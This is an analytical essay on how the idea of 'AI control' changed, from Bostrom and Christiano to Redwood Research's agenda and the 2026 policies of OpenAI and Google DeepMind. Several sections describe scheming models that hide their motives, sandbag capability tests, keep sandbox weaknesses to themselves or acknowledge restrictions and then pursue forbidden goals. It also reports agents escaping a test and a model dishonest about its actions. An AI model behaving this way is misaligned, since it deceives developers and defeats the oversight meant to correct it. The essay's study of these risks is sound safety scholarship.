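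They illustrate the danger with a system that learns to play a video game by maximising its score. If it finds a glitch that gives it an enormous score, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the game. A weaker system that would never have found the glitch might have played properly. So a more capable system can be worse at what its designers care about, even though the designers have changed nothing.

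Yudkowsky's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016) took this demand to its limit by asking what would happen if an AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the result would be bad, he asks why anybody would write a program that in some sense wanted to hurt them and lacked only the means. Boxes and tripwires can't help an AI pass this test, since an omnipotent system would get past all of them. Christiano's test is milder because it concerns only the kinds of progress that researchers choose to consider.

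### Methods that work for a while

Is it reasonable to reject a method because it will one day fail, if it would work when people first need it?

Christiano's best argument is that researchers who start years early add more by working on problems that companies' patches won't fix. In *A possible stance for AI control research*, he grants that some methods work very well on the AI of the time but become less reliable as AI improves, and he calls control "a minor issue" for those systems. Companies will patch products that misbehave because they want to sell them. He even expected ordinary AI researchers to take over the search for scalable methods eventually, at which point control would not need its own field.

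This is a good reason to choose one research project over another, but it doesn't show that a company with a dangerous model should refuse a safeguard that works on that model. Neither Christiano nor Taylor and colleagues quite say it should. Christiano offers scalability as an especially good goal for organising research and lists several alternatives, and Taylor and colleagues' complaint is about the long term.

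The standard also treats two very different failures alike. The imitating car's failure is visible and does little harm, since the car still drives about as well as a person while other cars improve. The button's failure is much worse, because the user keeps seeing plans that look excellent after the method has stopped working. It is reasonable to rely on a temporary method until it reaches its limit, provided that limit is visible. A method whose failure looks like success could be worse than nothing, because users would see no reason to look for a replacement.

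In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith argues against requiring safety at all scales. He thinks people shouldn't try to work out now how to build the most powerful AI systems possible, or assume that the same techniques must work at every level of capability. If people can get safe help from the first superintelligent systems, those systems can work on the next step. If those systems tried their hardest and found no safe way to continue, people would not have found one on their own. This replaces Christiano's demand with a weaker one, that a method should last until something better is ready. The first method must still meet a demanding standard, since in Carlsmith's case it has to work on a superintelligence.

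The choice between a scalable method and a temporary one depends partly on the chance of finding a successor to the temporary one, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, people have to get through two dangerous stages of AI progress and have time beforehand for only one project. A scalable method would cover both stages but has only a 20% chance of being ready for the first. A temporary method has an 80% chance of getting people through the first stage and is useless in the second. If they then have a 50% chance of finding a successor in time, the temporary method gives them a 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, chance of getting through both stages, twice that of the scalable method. If the chance of finding a successor is only 20%, the total falls to 16% and the scalable method is better. The two methods are equally good when that chance is 25%. If there is time for both projects, they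 succeed or fail independently, and the chance of finding a successor is 50%, the chance of getting through both stages is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52%.

So the argument for rejecting temporary methods holds only if the chance of finding a successor is low or researchers are scarce. They were scarce in 2015, when Christiano thought that no more than a handful of full-time researchers were working on the most promising problems.

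He also accepted that buying time can be very valuable. In *Handling destructive technology* (2016), he conceded that solving AI control, in his sense, would only be "delaying the inevitable" need for global coordination, since some other destructive technology might follow. In his crude model, P1 is the probability that the world learns to coordinate before AI would be catastrophic without control, and P2 is the probability that it does so before the next such danger. Solving AI control raises the chance of coordinating in time from P1 to P2. If these are 30% and 50%, the delay adds 20 percentage points.

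Nobody can test a method on systems that don't exist. Christiano says that judging whether a method scales takes theoretical analysis, and that trying it on current systems makes the analysis easier. The analysis can still be wrong about which techniques will matter. One critic pointed out that someone taking his approach in an earlier period would have worked on controlling expert systems, programs that follow rules written by human specialists, and that this work would be little use today. Christiano replied that such work sounded pretty good to him compared with a head start on more abstract questions. He argued that even a 10% chance of expert systems going far beyond human ability would have been a large consideration. That is a fair defence of the bet, but it implies that a "scalable" method may scale only for a kind of AI that never becomes powerful.

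### From "control" to "alignment"

Christiano's use of "control" was awkward from the start, because Bostrom's capability control limits what a machine can do, while Christiano wanted machines to do as much as possible, for the right ends. In *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (November 2016), he arranged the three terms from broad to narrow. Safety covered all the risks from AI. Control meant making sure that AI systems try to do the right thing and don't pursue the wrong one. Value alignment meant understanding how to build systems that share human preferences.

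The January 2017 slides have "control" in the title and "aligned" nearly everywhere else. Later that year, in an email discussion with people at MIRI, Rob Bensinger objected to "control" and suggested "AI alignment" as the name for getting the machine to do what its makers want, which Bostrom had treated as the second agency problem. Christiano agreed to switch.

In April 2018 Christiano defined an AI as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, a definition that many researchers now use. An assistant who buys apples for a woman who prefers oranges is still aligned if he thought she wanted apples. More knowledge would make him better at the job without making him more aligned.

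This definition leaves out part of what Christiano had asked for in 2015, though he kept efficiency and scalability as separate requirements. A car that copies a careful driver arguably meets the definition, however late the car brakes. The researcher Wei Dai objected that MIRI had been using "alignment" more broadly, and that the narrow definition makes problems such as helping people understand their own values look less urgent. Christiano conceded that a definition shouldn't settle which problems matter most, but he still wanted a word for the narrower problem.

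Christiano also distinguished alignment from Bostrom's control problem, which is how to cope with the possibility that an AI's preferences differ from its operator's. Alignment is one approach to that problem. It tries to prevent the difference, so it excludes methods such as putting the AI in a very secure box. He saw a tentative consensus in favour of alignment.

In an essay for OpenMind, Russell still used "the AI control problem" for systems of arbitrarily high intelligence. But researchers who followed Christiano no longer had a separate name for measures to contain a system that might already be misaligned. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* uses "control" for such measures, though their proponents do not expect them to scale indefinitely.

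## The AI control agenda since 2023 and its central argument

By 2023 the word "control" was again available for a new meaning, and Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave it a narrower one. They first used it this way in a December 2023 paper, written with two colleagues, which tested safety measures around a language model that wrote code. They made the general case in a January 2024 essay. By their definition, a developer has a model under control if the safety measures around it would prevent unacceptably bad outcomes even if the model tried to cause them.

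The definition applies to a model together with its surroundings. The same model could be under control in a company that checks its work and gives it few privileges, and out of control in a company that lets it run the data centre. Control also comes in degrees, since no set of measures brings the chance of disaster to zero.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris knew that the idea had a poor reputation. Machine-learning researchers new to the idea that AI might seize power often suggest watching and restricting it. People who had worried about this for longer had mostly rejected the suggestion, because scheming systems would hide their motives, help one another and work around the restrictions. Greenblatt and Shlegeris agree that a proposal that ignores this will fail. They claim only that, with substantial effort but no scientific breakthrough, a developer can greatly reduce the risk from the first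 AI systems that matter.

They describe two lines of defence, which are alignment, mostly meaning in their essay that the model isn't scheming, and control, meaning that its scheming would fail. Scheming leads to catastrophe only if both defences fail, so if a model has a 10% chance of scheming and a scheming model would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe from scheming is 1%.

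### A firm with compromised employees

AI control follows the model of corporate security. A company that takes security seriously assumes that some of its employees are compromised, because it cannot make sure that none are. A bank, for example, sets up procedures that prevent any cashier from emptying the vault alone, rather than trying to prove that every cashier is honest. It can judge whether those procedures would work much more easily than it can judge a cashier's character.

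Monitoring is meant to detect a model's harmful actions in time to stop them. In trusted editing, a weaker, trusted model revises the work of a stronger, untrusted one, so that the developer keeps most of the quality with less risk of hidden sabotage. In control evaluations, people play the part of a hostile model to estimate whether all the measures together would hold against one.

In the talk *AI Control*, Mary Phuong explains one important way the comparison with employees fails. A company will tend to give most of its work to whichever model is best at it, so if that model is misaligned, a large part of the company's AI workforce is misaligned at the same time.

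A firm with 1,000 employees, each with an independent 1% chance of being a traitor, should expect about ten traitors and 990 loyal colleagues who might notice them. If the firm instead runs 1,000 copies of a model that has a 1% chance of being misaligned, the expected number of traitors is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000, with no loyal copy to report them. Having one copy check another is therefore a much weaker safeguard than having one employee check another.

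### Five premises

The argument for relying on control has five premises.

1. Nobody can yet verify what a capable model wants.
2. Developers can put an upper limit on what it is able to do.
3. Human testers can match the model at finding ways past the safeguards.
4. Catching a model in the act counts as success, because its developer will then change course.
5. The first AI systems able to reduce the danger from later ones will still be weak enough to control.

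If all five are true, a developer can get extremely valuable work out of a model without trusting it.

#### Motives and abilities

Bostrom's treacherous turn is the reason to doubt a model that behaves well, but bad behaviour is more informative. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model was not always honest about what it had done, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Alignment tests can therefore show that a model is misaligned, but they can't certify that it is aligned. OpenAI concedes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

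This is the best supported of the five premises, although it may not stay true. Greenblatt and Shlegeris accept that a reliable method of ruling out scheming would make control unnecessary. In 2024 the only method they trusted was showing that a model was too weak to scheme. They thought GPT-4 was obviously too weak, and could therefore help monitor stronger models. They said they would be much more pessimistic about control if GPT-4 were capable of scheming.

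A model's abilities seem easier to establish than its intentions, because developers can test what it can do without trusting what it says it wants. But a scheming model has a reason to underperform on these tests to appear less capable. Greenblatt and Shlegeris answer that developers can train the model on the task in question, and that early models would find it hard to keep failing deliberately under such training. This is plausible for tasks with a clear score, but less so for tasks that nobody knows how to grade.

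To keep their risk estimate cautious, Greenblatt and Shlegeris also exclude any safeguard that depends on reading the model's internal workings, because nobody knows whether it would work on a schemer. This is stricter than current practice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that begins with detectors of this kind. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would not object to using the detectors, but they would leave them out of the risk estimate.

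Two episodes in 2026 showed that OpenAI, a leading developer, had misjudged the limits of its models' abilities. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the company's tests before deployment had not captured. In the same month, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely only on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated computing environment) to contain highly capable models. These episodes don't prove that developers can't bound a model's abilities.

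#### Testers who match the model

If testers are at least as good as the model at finding a way past the safeguards, and they find none, the model would probably find none either. If the testers are worse, their failure is only weak evidence that the safeguards would stop the model.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris think that testers can match early models because testers are in a much better position. The testers have months to think, colleagues to help them, and full knowledge of the safeguards. They can also learn from a failed attempt and try again, while a model that fails may not get another chance.

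Extra time can make up for a tester being somewhat less clever than a model, but not for every difference in ability. A tester with a 1% chance of finding a certain weakness on any one day has about a 95% chance of finding it in 300 days. A model ten times as good, with one day to think, has only a 10% chance. But this assumes that each day's search is an independent attempt. If no human would think of the weakness, 300 days are no better than one.

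OpenAI says that teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape its training environment, and that it fixes the weaknesses they find. This is sensible, but a scheming model might not report a weakness it found. The tests therefore provide strong evidence when they reveal a weakness, but weaker evidence that the environment is secure when they don't.

#### Catching the model

Greenblatt and Shlegeris set a limited goal, which is to keep a scheming model from causing a catastrophe before someone catches it. Catching the model therefore counts as a success in a control evaluation. They expect that the developer would then have clear evidence of serious misalignment, and would be much more likely to shut the model down until the developer had a credible solution.

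The goal makes detection very valuable, even if detection stops nothing by itself. For example, a model might make repeated attempts, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a 49% chance of being caught, and a 50% chance of failing unnoticed. The probability that the model causes a catastrophe before it is caught is then 1/(1 + 49), or 2%. If the developer notices only 4% of attempts, the probability rises to 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

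These figures assume that the developer stops at the first capture. If it continues without changing anything and stops only at the second, the 2% becomes almost 4%. The premise therefore depends partly on how companies behave, which a red team cannot test. After the unwanted actions in July, OpenAI paused access to the model, added safeguards and then restored limited access.

The developer must also treat a model's attempt to misbehave as evidence. thezvi complains that OpenAI's September guidelines on training do not count an attempt as a misalignment incident if safeguards stop it or the model gives up for tactical reasons. A developer could learn from those cases with the least harm.

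#### Useful before uncontrollable

The last premise is that models will become very dangerous and transformatively useful before they become uncontrollable, as Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect. By "transformatively useful" they mean able to reduce the risk from later AI substantially, probably by greatly speeding up research and development, perhaps by a factor of 30. They think a model about as capable as a top human scientist would be enough, since a developer could run a huge number of fast copies. The model would not need any ability that would still baffle a team of people after months of study.

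They argue that a developer need not hurry past this stage. In their example, the safeguards take three months to set up, and people working alone would need 30 years for the research that makes all earlier safety work obsolete. With AI that speeds up research 30 times, the research takes a year and the whole project takes 15 months. With AI that speeds it up 3,000 times, the research takes under four days, but the project still takes over three months. Speeding up the research another hundred times therefore cuts the total only to about a fifth, and the AI that does it may be much harder to control.

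The premise could fail if models become extraordinary at something dangerous while still mediocre at research. Greenblatt and Shlegeris name three such skills: hacking, persuasion, and manipulating scientific or conceptual arguments. They expected these skills to improve roughly in step with general ability. Hacking now looks worrying, because in August 2026 OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its model Astra might reach "Critical", the top level on its cyber capability scale. Astra may also be very good at research, in which case the premise still holds, but by a smaller margin than a reader of the essay would have guessed in 2024.

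Useful work also has to be correct, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that slop is a greater danger than sabotage.

### What a measured risk of 1% means

Greenblatt and Shlegeris think their own method can understate the risk. If a control evaluation gives a scheming model less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, they think the real chance is probably more like 5% to 20%, because the testers may have missed the best plan for causing one, or the model may have hidden an ability.

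They don't derive this range, but a simple model gives a feeling for it. Let q be the probability that the evaluation is badly flawed, and suppose that a scheming model would then have an even chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk, given scheming, is

(1 − q) × 1% + q × 50%.

If q is 8%, this comes to about 5%, and if q is 39%, it comes to about 20%. The correction therefore implies that a careful evaluation has between an 8% and a 39% chance of being seriously wrong, which doesn't seem excessive for a new kind of test.

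Nearly all of the remaining risk now comes from the test rather than the safeguards. With q at 8%, improving the safeguards enough to cut the measured risk from 1% to 0.1% lowers the total risk only from 4.9% to 4.1%. Halving q instead would lower the total to 3%.

To get the overall risk, the developer multiplies by the chance that the model is scheming at all. Nobody knows that chance, but if it were 20%, the overall risk would be 0.2% under the uncorrected calculation and 1% to 4% under the corrected one. If a developer trained ten such models in succession, with independent risks, the corrected total would be between about 10% and 34%.

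Even this may be too low, because the models most likely to scheme may also be the best at it. Suppose a developer can't tell whether its new model is weak or strong and considers both equally likely. A weak model has a 2% chance of scheming, and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. For a strong model the figures are 38% and 39%. Both averages are 20%, and multiplying them gives an overall risk of 4%. The correct figure is 7.4%, because nearly all the schemers are strong.

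Greenblatt and Shlegeris would like developers to have both alignment and control. They allow that a developer under extreme pressure might have to rely on control alone to deploy a model it knows to be catastrophically misaligned. Scheming would then be certain or nearly so, and by their own correction the risk would be 5% to 20%. Taking that risk could make sense only if the alternatives were terrible.

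### How the question changed

The five questions about control separate this notion from the three earlier ones.

| Question | Bostrom | Russell | Christiano, on "AI control" in 2015 | AI control since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds control? | The people who build the machine | People in general, whose preferences it serves | The people an AI system works for | The developer |
| Over what? | A superintelligence, and with it the future | Machines more powerful than people | How well AI uses its abilities for its users | What one model can bring about under one set of safeguards |
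| Against which failure? | A machine that hides its goals until it can seize power | A machine that faithfully pursues a badly stated objective | A growing gap between serving human values and serving simpler goals | A catastrophe that a scheming model causes on purpose |
| For how long? | Indefinitely | Indefinitely | For as long as AI improves in foreseeable ways | Until models become too capable and other methods have to take over |
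| With what assumption about motives? | Hostile if capability control is to work, good if motivation selection has worked | It cares only about human preferences and is unsure what they are | The method should produce a system that tries to help | Possibly hostile, so the safeguards must not rely on goodwill |

The newest notion of AI control is the most modest in nearly every row of the table, but it assumes the worst about a model's motives. Researchers who adopt it no longer hope for a permanent solution and instead look for safeguards that would work against a model with the worst motives.

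Some of this change came from how AI developed. Bostrom had to reason about a machine of unknown design, while Greenblatt and Shlegeris could experiment on language models that were already useful and did much of their harder reasoning in words people could read. Progress was also gradual enough to leave older, weaker models that could help monitor newer ones. If the first dangerous system had arrived in one leap, as Bostrom feared, no weaker model such as GPT-4 would have been available for this. A few known companies now build the most capable models and run them on computers they control, so regulators know whom to ask for a control evaluation, which nobody knew in 2014.

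The rest of the narrowing came from choosing a tractable problem. Greenblatt and Shlegeris considered only the first transformatively useful systems and only catastrophes that a model intends, and they left aside what a developer does with a model that obeys. They chose these limits because they wanted a strategy that would be ready to use without new science, not because anything about language models requires them. They suggest that a laboratory with one strong safety team and one weaker team should assign control work to the strong one, since they thought that the quality of that work would make more difference to the risk from scheming over the next eight years. This is a judgement about where effort is most useful, so somebody who thinks that companies will misuse obedient models, or that the dangerous period will begin after control has failed, could accept all their facts and choose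 a different problem.

#### Is it still the same problem?

AI control could be the first stage of solving the old problem of controlling superintelligence. Greenblatt and Shlegeris define transformatively useful AI by how it helps deal with the AI that comes after it, and they expect developers to move on to more scalable methods, most obviously alignment, before building anything wildly superintelligent. On this reading, they have divided Bostrom's task in two and started with the easier half. That describes their intentions accurately, but it will describe what they have achieved only if somebody completes the second half.

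AI control could also be capability control again, for a limited period. Its sandboxes correspond to boxes, and its monitors that pause a model correspond to tripwires. Greenblatt and Shlegeris, like Bostrom, expect such measures to work only for a time. AI control adds tests that estimate how well the measures would work, and trusted models that help apply them. Its box is also much less strict than one that lets out only a "yes" or "no", since a controlled model writes software and does research all day, and the developer tries to keep the benefits of that work while limiting the harm.

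Alternatively, the subject may have changed from the fate of humanity to the security of a company. The vocabulary gives this reading some support. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) describes a classification of threats in which "loss of control" includes a model setting up a hidden, unmonitored copy of itself inside the company. That would be alarming, but humanity could recover from it, unlike the loss of control Bostrom described.

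The comparison with capability control fits best, because it describes what developers do and why they expect these safeguards to stop working. A developer is working on the first stage of Bostrom's problem if it uses the time the safeguards provide to learn how to align stronger models, but it is working on a different problem if it uses them only to ship its next product, even if the monitoring is identical.

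### Control in the laboratories in 2026

By 2026 the assumption that a company's own models might work against it had moved from research papers into company policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European law on advanced AI, covers its released models and, in some cases, models that only its employees use, because those internal models could circumvent oversight.

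Google DeepMind has adopted both the idea of AI control and the term. Its AI Control Roadmap, published in June (Google DeepMind, 2026), keeps alignment as the primary defence for agents working inside Google and adds a second layer that treats those agents as potentially misaligned. The company compares this layer to a driving instructor with dual controls. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) stresses that treating agents as potentially misaligned is an assumption for security planning, similar to how firms think about insider threats, rather than a finding that the agents are hostile.

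The limited evidence available points to a milder fault. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* reports that a review of one million coding tasks found overzealousness but no malice. That is reassuring about accidents but less so about scheming, because a competent schemer would also have produced a clean record. The same monitoring can still be used against both.

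The Hugging Face incident made OpenAI move faster on safeguards. In August it named three for developing more capable models: monitoring, alignment, and security measures that limit what a model can reach. It estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing used to run the models being monitored. In 2024 Greenblatt and Shlegeris had guessed that control might take 10% of a laboratory's resources by the time AI had doubled the laboratory's speed. The two percentages measure different things, but both are large enough that a company in a hurry would be tempted to cut back on control.

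OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, so that all three safeguards can grow with the models' abilities. This is close to what Christiano asked for in 2015. Greenblatt and Shlegeris are more doubtful, because the models a developer can trust are the weak ones.

On 28 September OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It now believes that laboratories should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because it doubts that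 it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines require evidence on alignment training, containment and monitoring, and that they cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. According to the Chinese report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the team that wrote the safety case must write a dissent looking for its weaknesses, and each senior reviewer can veto the training run.

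A control argument in Greenblatt and Shlegeris's sense would fit into such a document, but it would have to stand alone and show that containment and monitoring suffice even if the model is scheming. A safety case that adds up evidence from all three areas can reach an acceptable total partly because the model seems aligned, and that evidence is worthless if the model is deceiving everyone. thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full, but still not enough for a sufficiently advanced system.

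By November OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access. It relied more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when alignment is less certain, and gave more weight to alignment and system-level controls as models gained broader access. It also gave outsiders access, as Greenblatt and Shlegeris had suggested. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that a team of six from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it. thezvi welcomes the work but objects that the team has less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

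#### Yielding to a stop signal

In *Position*, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) argue that alignment is necessary but not sufficient for safety, and that developers should also aim for "controllability", a concept close to AI control. They call an AI system controllable if people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain it while it is running, and if it stays useful when nobody intervenes. They want the system to treat interventions as binding, keep respecting them over many steps, and leave records that others can inspect. In their tests, agents often acknowledged a restriction and then continued to pursue the forbidden goal.

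This differs from what Greenblatt and Shlegeris want. An agent that ignores every order to stop, but has no access to anything it could damage, is under control by their definition but fails the test of controllability. A schemer could pass that test without being under control, by obeying every stop signal until it mattered. Li and colleagues partly address this by proposing that a separate layer of software enforce the signals, so that stopping doesn't depend on the agent's willingness. Their proposal comes closer to AI control the more it relies on that layer.

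#### The older meaning persists

Laboratories still use "control" in the broad sense too. In a September statement on AI that improves itself without human involvement, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI wrote that whether to proceed must depend on "our ability to preserve human control". It meant people's power to direct AI development as a whole, which no safeguard around a single model could secure.

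By December Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were proposing limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, as the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They are more worried about this than some of the researchers who turned to alignment to make control unnecessary. To pass the first limit, a company would mainly have to show that it can still monitor its models, so OpenAI is making the narrow notion of control a condition for moving on to the broad problem.

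### Does control wrong the model?

Greenblatt and Shlegeris compare an untrusted model to an employee who may be compromised. Unlike a controlled model, however, an employee agreed to take the job, gets paid for it and can resign. The model's developer monitors it, tests it in staged situations, confines it and may retrain it to have different goals. If models have interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for them, this treatment seems to wrong them. It also affects innocent models, because the developer applies it to every model that might be scheming.

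Nobody knows whether any model has interests. Pursuing a goal can't be enough, since even a thermostat does that in a weak sense. But the objection is most troubling for the models that most need to be controlled, because a model that can plan against its developer for months is more likely to have interests than a chatbot that looks up flight times.

Defenders of control can reply that people accept similar treatment of humans, who certainly have interests. A health authority may quarantine a traveller who has done nothing wrong and is probably healthy, if the disease is deadly enough and no milder measure would work. It must give her decent conditions and release her once the danger is over. By the same reasoning, a developer may control a model while nobody can verify its motives, but owes it whatever good treatment would reduce safety only slightly, such as sparing it needless distress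 and keeping any promises made to it. Relying on alignment instead would not obviously be kinder, since alignment training changes the model's motives, while control only limits what it can do.

Quarantine is an imperfect comparison, though. Nobody planned the traveller's illness, whereas the developer built the model to profit from its work, knowing it might be dangerous. Quarantine also ends after a few weeks, while a model could remain under suspicion for as long as it runs if nobody learns to verify its motives. The reply therefore defends controlling a dangerous model that already exists much better than it defends building one.

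## Whether controlled AI can solve the alignment of stronger AI

Proponents of AI control hope that AI systems still weak enough to be controlled will help developers work out how to align stronger ones. If this fails, control will have protected people from the less dangerous systems but left them unprepared for the more dangerous ones. John Wentworth argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025) that this is the likely outcome.

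### How early AI could fail without scheming

Wentworth begins with a deliberately simple model in which developers first build early transformatively useful AI, about as capable as a human, and later build superintelligence. He thinks superintelligence will very probably kill everyone, or permanently take away their power, unless people solve some hard technical problems before building it. Nobody currently knows how to solve them.

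Early AI is much less dangerous than superintelligence. Wentworth considers 2% to 20% a sensible range for the chance that early AI schemes successfully, so most of the total danger comes later. The most important question about early AI is therefore whether it solves the problems of superintelligence, which it could fail to do without any scheming.

In the scenario he considers most likely, a laboratory asks its early AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone, but it produces slop, work that looks right to its reviewers and is wrong. The alignment team can't test the proposal on a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, and all its experience is with weaker systems. The team approves the proposal, the laboratory builds the superintelligence, and people discover the mistake too late or never.

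The obvious precautions may not help. If the team asks the AI to look for holes in its own proposal, the AI may give reassuring arguments with subtle flaws, because an argument that convinces the researchers is easier to find than a solution. Someone may examine the AI with clever tools and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, but an honest AI can still be wrong. In other versions of the scenario, the laboratory is at fault. It never asks the question, wants only the appearance of safety, or simplifies a good solution so much that it no longer works. Those versions count against alignment research as much as against control, since a careless laboratory can ignore either.

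A more realistic model would have many generations of AI between the first useful systems and superintelligence. Wentworth thinks the difficulty would be the same. The last generation before superintelligence has to solve the alignment of superintelligence, the generation before that has to get its successor to do so, and so on back to the people who start the chain. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of success, the whole chain has a 33% chance. But smaller steps are probably easier, so a chain of them could still be safer than one large step.

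Wentworth doubts that control research will also teach lessons that apply to superintelligence, and says that control researchers mostly don't expect it to either. He imagines a later system whose written reasoning is as long as the records of an entire society, so nobody could read more than a fraction of it. Some of it would probably be about deception even if the system as a whole were aligned. The words might also reveal little about what the system would do, just as a charity can talk constantly about poverty without reducing it.

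### The replies

Shlegeris called this a reasonable account of the limitations of control, but found it very unconvincing as an argument for devoting less than about 20% of all safety research to control. It seemed robustly good to him to stop early AI from escaping or from sabotaging research on a large scale, and he felt the burden of proof lay with people who would ignore the problem. He conceded that he had not justified a numerical estimate in detail, which would require him to forecast, for example, whether escaped schemers might push developers into building a superintelligence they couldn't control.

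He also described the field more broadly than Wentworth had. He counted getting useful research out of a model that is trying to sabotage it as a control problem, although researchers had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that is technically simpler. He was also keen on work to get useful research out of honest models, but he did not count it as control, so his definition leaves out the problem of slop.

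Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that this reply had not really argued against the core of his critique, and that he had not argued against Shlegeris's central belief either. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with the other problems, while Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth was content to leave the disagreement unresolved because he did not think every debate was worth having.

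### Where the danger lies

One reader of the exchange applied the two-stage model to a hypothetical case in which early AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and superintelligence a 99% chance. The chance of surviving both is then 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. The reader then supposed that a billion dollars could either halve the risk from early AI or reduce the risk from superintelligence from 99% to 98%.

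Each of these changes roughly halves the odds of disaster, though they may look very unequal. A 99% risk means odds of 99 to 1, and halving them gives 49.5 to 1, or about 98%. A 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9, and halving them gives 1 to 18, or about 5%. The last three rows of the table show the same change in a world where both stages are equally dangerous.

| | Risk from early AI | Risk from superintelligence | Chance of surviving both |
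|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 99% | 0.9% |
| Money goes to control | 5% | 99% | 0.95% |
| Money goes to alignment | 10% | 98% | 1.8% |
| Starting point with equal risks | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Money goes to control | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Money goes to alignment | 50% | 33% | 33% |

With the reader's numbers, the gain from alignment is 18 times the gain from control. The reader still concluded that both were worth paying for, because even a small increase in humanity's chance of survival is cheap at a billion dollars. That is reasonable if money is the only limit, but if the same few researchers have to choose between the two, the difference in gains supports Wentworth's position.

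If the two stages are equally risky, the two gains are equal. Halving the odds of disaster in a stage with risk p multiplies the chance of survival by 2/(2 − p), so the effort does more good in the more dangerous stage. Somebody who thinks early AI is more dangerous than what follows should therefore prefer control. This assumes that a given effort improves the odds equally in either stage. If nobody has a promising way to align a superintelligence, that assumption overstates the value of working on alignment.

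The model also treats the stages as separate, although control can affect both. A scheming model might leave everybody alive but secretly sabotage the alignment research. Suppose that sabotage is 20% likely and leaves no chance of surviving superintelligence, and that the average chance of surviving superintelligence is still 1%. If control halves both the chance of sabotage and the 10% risk of an early catastrophe, the chance of surviving both stages rises from 0.9% to about 1.07%. That is over three times the gain in the table, but still much less than the gain from alignment. Control would match alignment's gain only if sabotage were about 64% likely to begin with. The result therefore depends heavily on how likely early AI is to scheme, which Wentworth and Shlegeris left open.

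### A way out before superintelligence

Control's proponents answer part of Wentworth's story by arguing that early AI need not align a superintelligence directly. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Greenblatt describes a nearer goal. People would defer to AI systems, letting them do virtually all the work of developing more capable and better aligned successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. He thinks this is safest with systems only slightly more capable than automating safety research requires. The systems would have to be trustworthy but would still be well short of superintelligence.

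That is an easier target because controlled systems would only have to help people build and recognise a trustworthy researcher of roughly human ability, and people can still check much of what such a researcher does. But a great deal would depend on the decision to trust the systems. If the evidence for trusting them is slop, the people who accept it also hand over the work of finding later mistakes. The systems could also be honest but not good enough at the research, as honest human scientists have often been.

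In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith defends a similar goal, which he calls an "alignment MVP", after the "minimum viable product" that a start-up sells first. It is an AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence unaided could build an alignment MVP too. They may be able to build the MVP even if they couldn't build the superintelligence unaided. Carlsmith expects any AI able to take control from people to be able to do alignment research at this level. If so, systems with the needed abilities will probably exist for at least a while before the worst danger, and the problem is to get good work out of them safely.

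He thinks people could use such AI without handing everything over to it. They could let the research run at full speed, read it as it comes out, and intervene only when they find a problem. This keeps them useful for as long as they can recognise problems.

### Research that is hard to check

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge it. He calls the kind that is easiest to judge "number go up", because success means improving a measurement, such as how often a model gives dishonest answers. In "normal science", people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but further experiments or mathematics can correct them. In "conceptual research", which includes philosophy and much thinking about the future, people mostly have to rely on thinking the question through, and they have a much poorer record of reaching agreement.

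Alignment research includes all three. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the parts that people can test by experiment or check formally. He would then use a huge amount of this automated work to improve the methods for judging the conceptual part, for example by studying when AI systems behave well on tasks nobody can grade.

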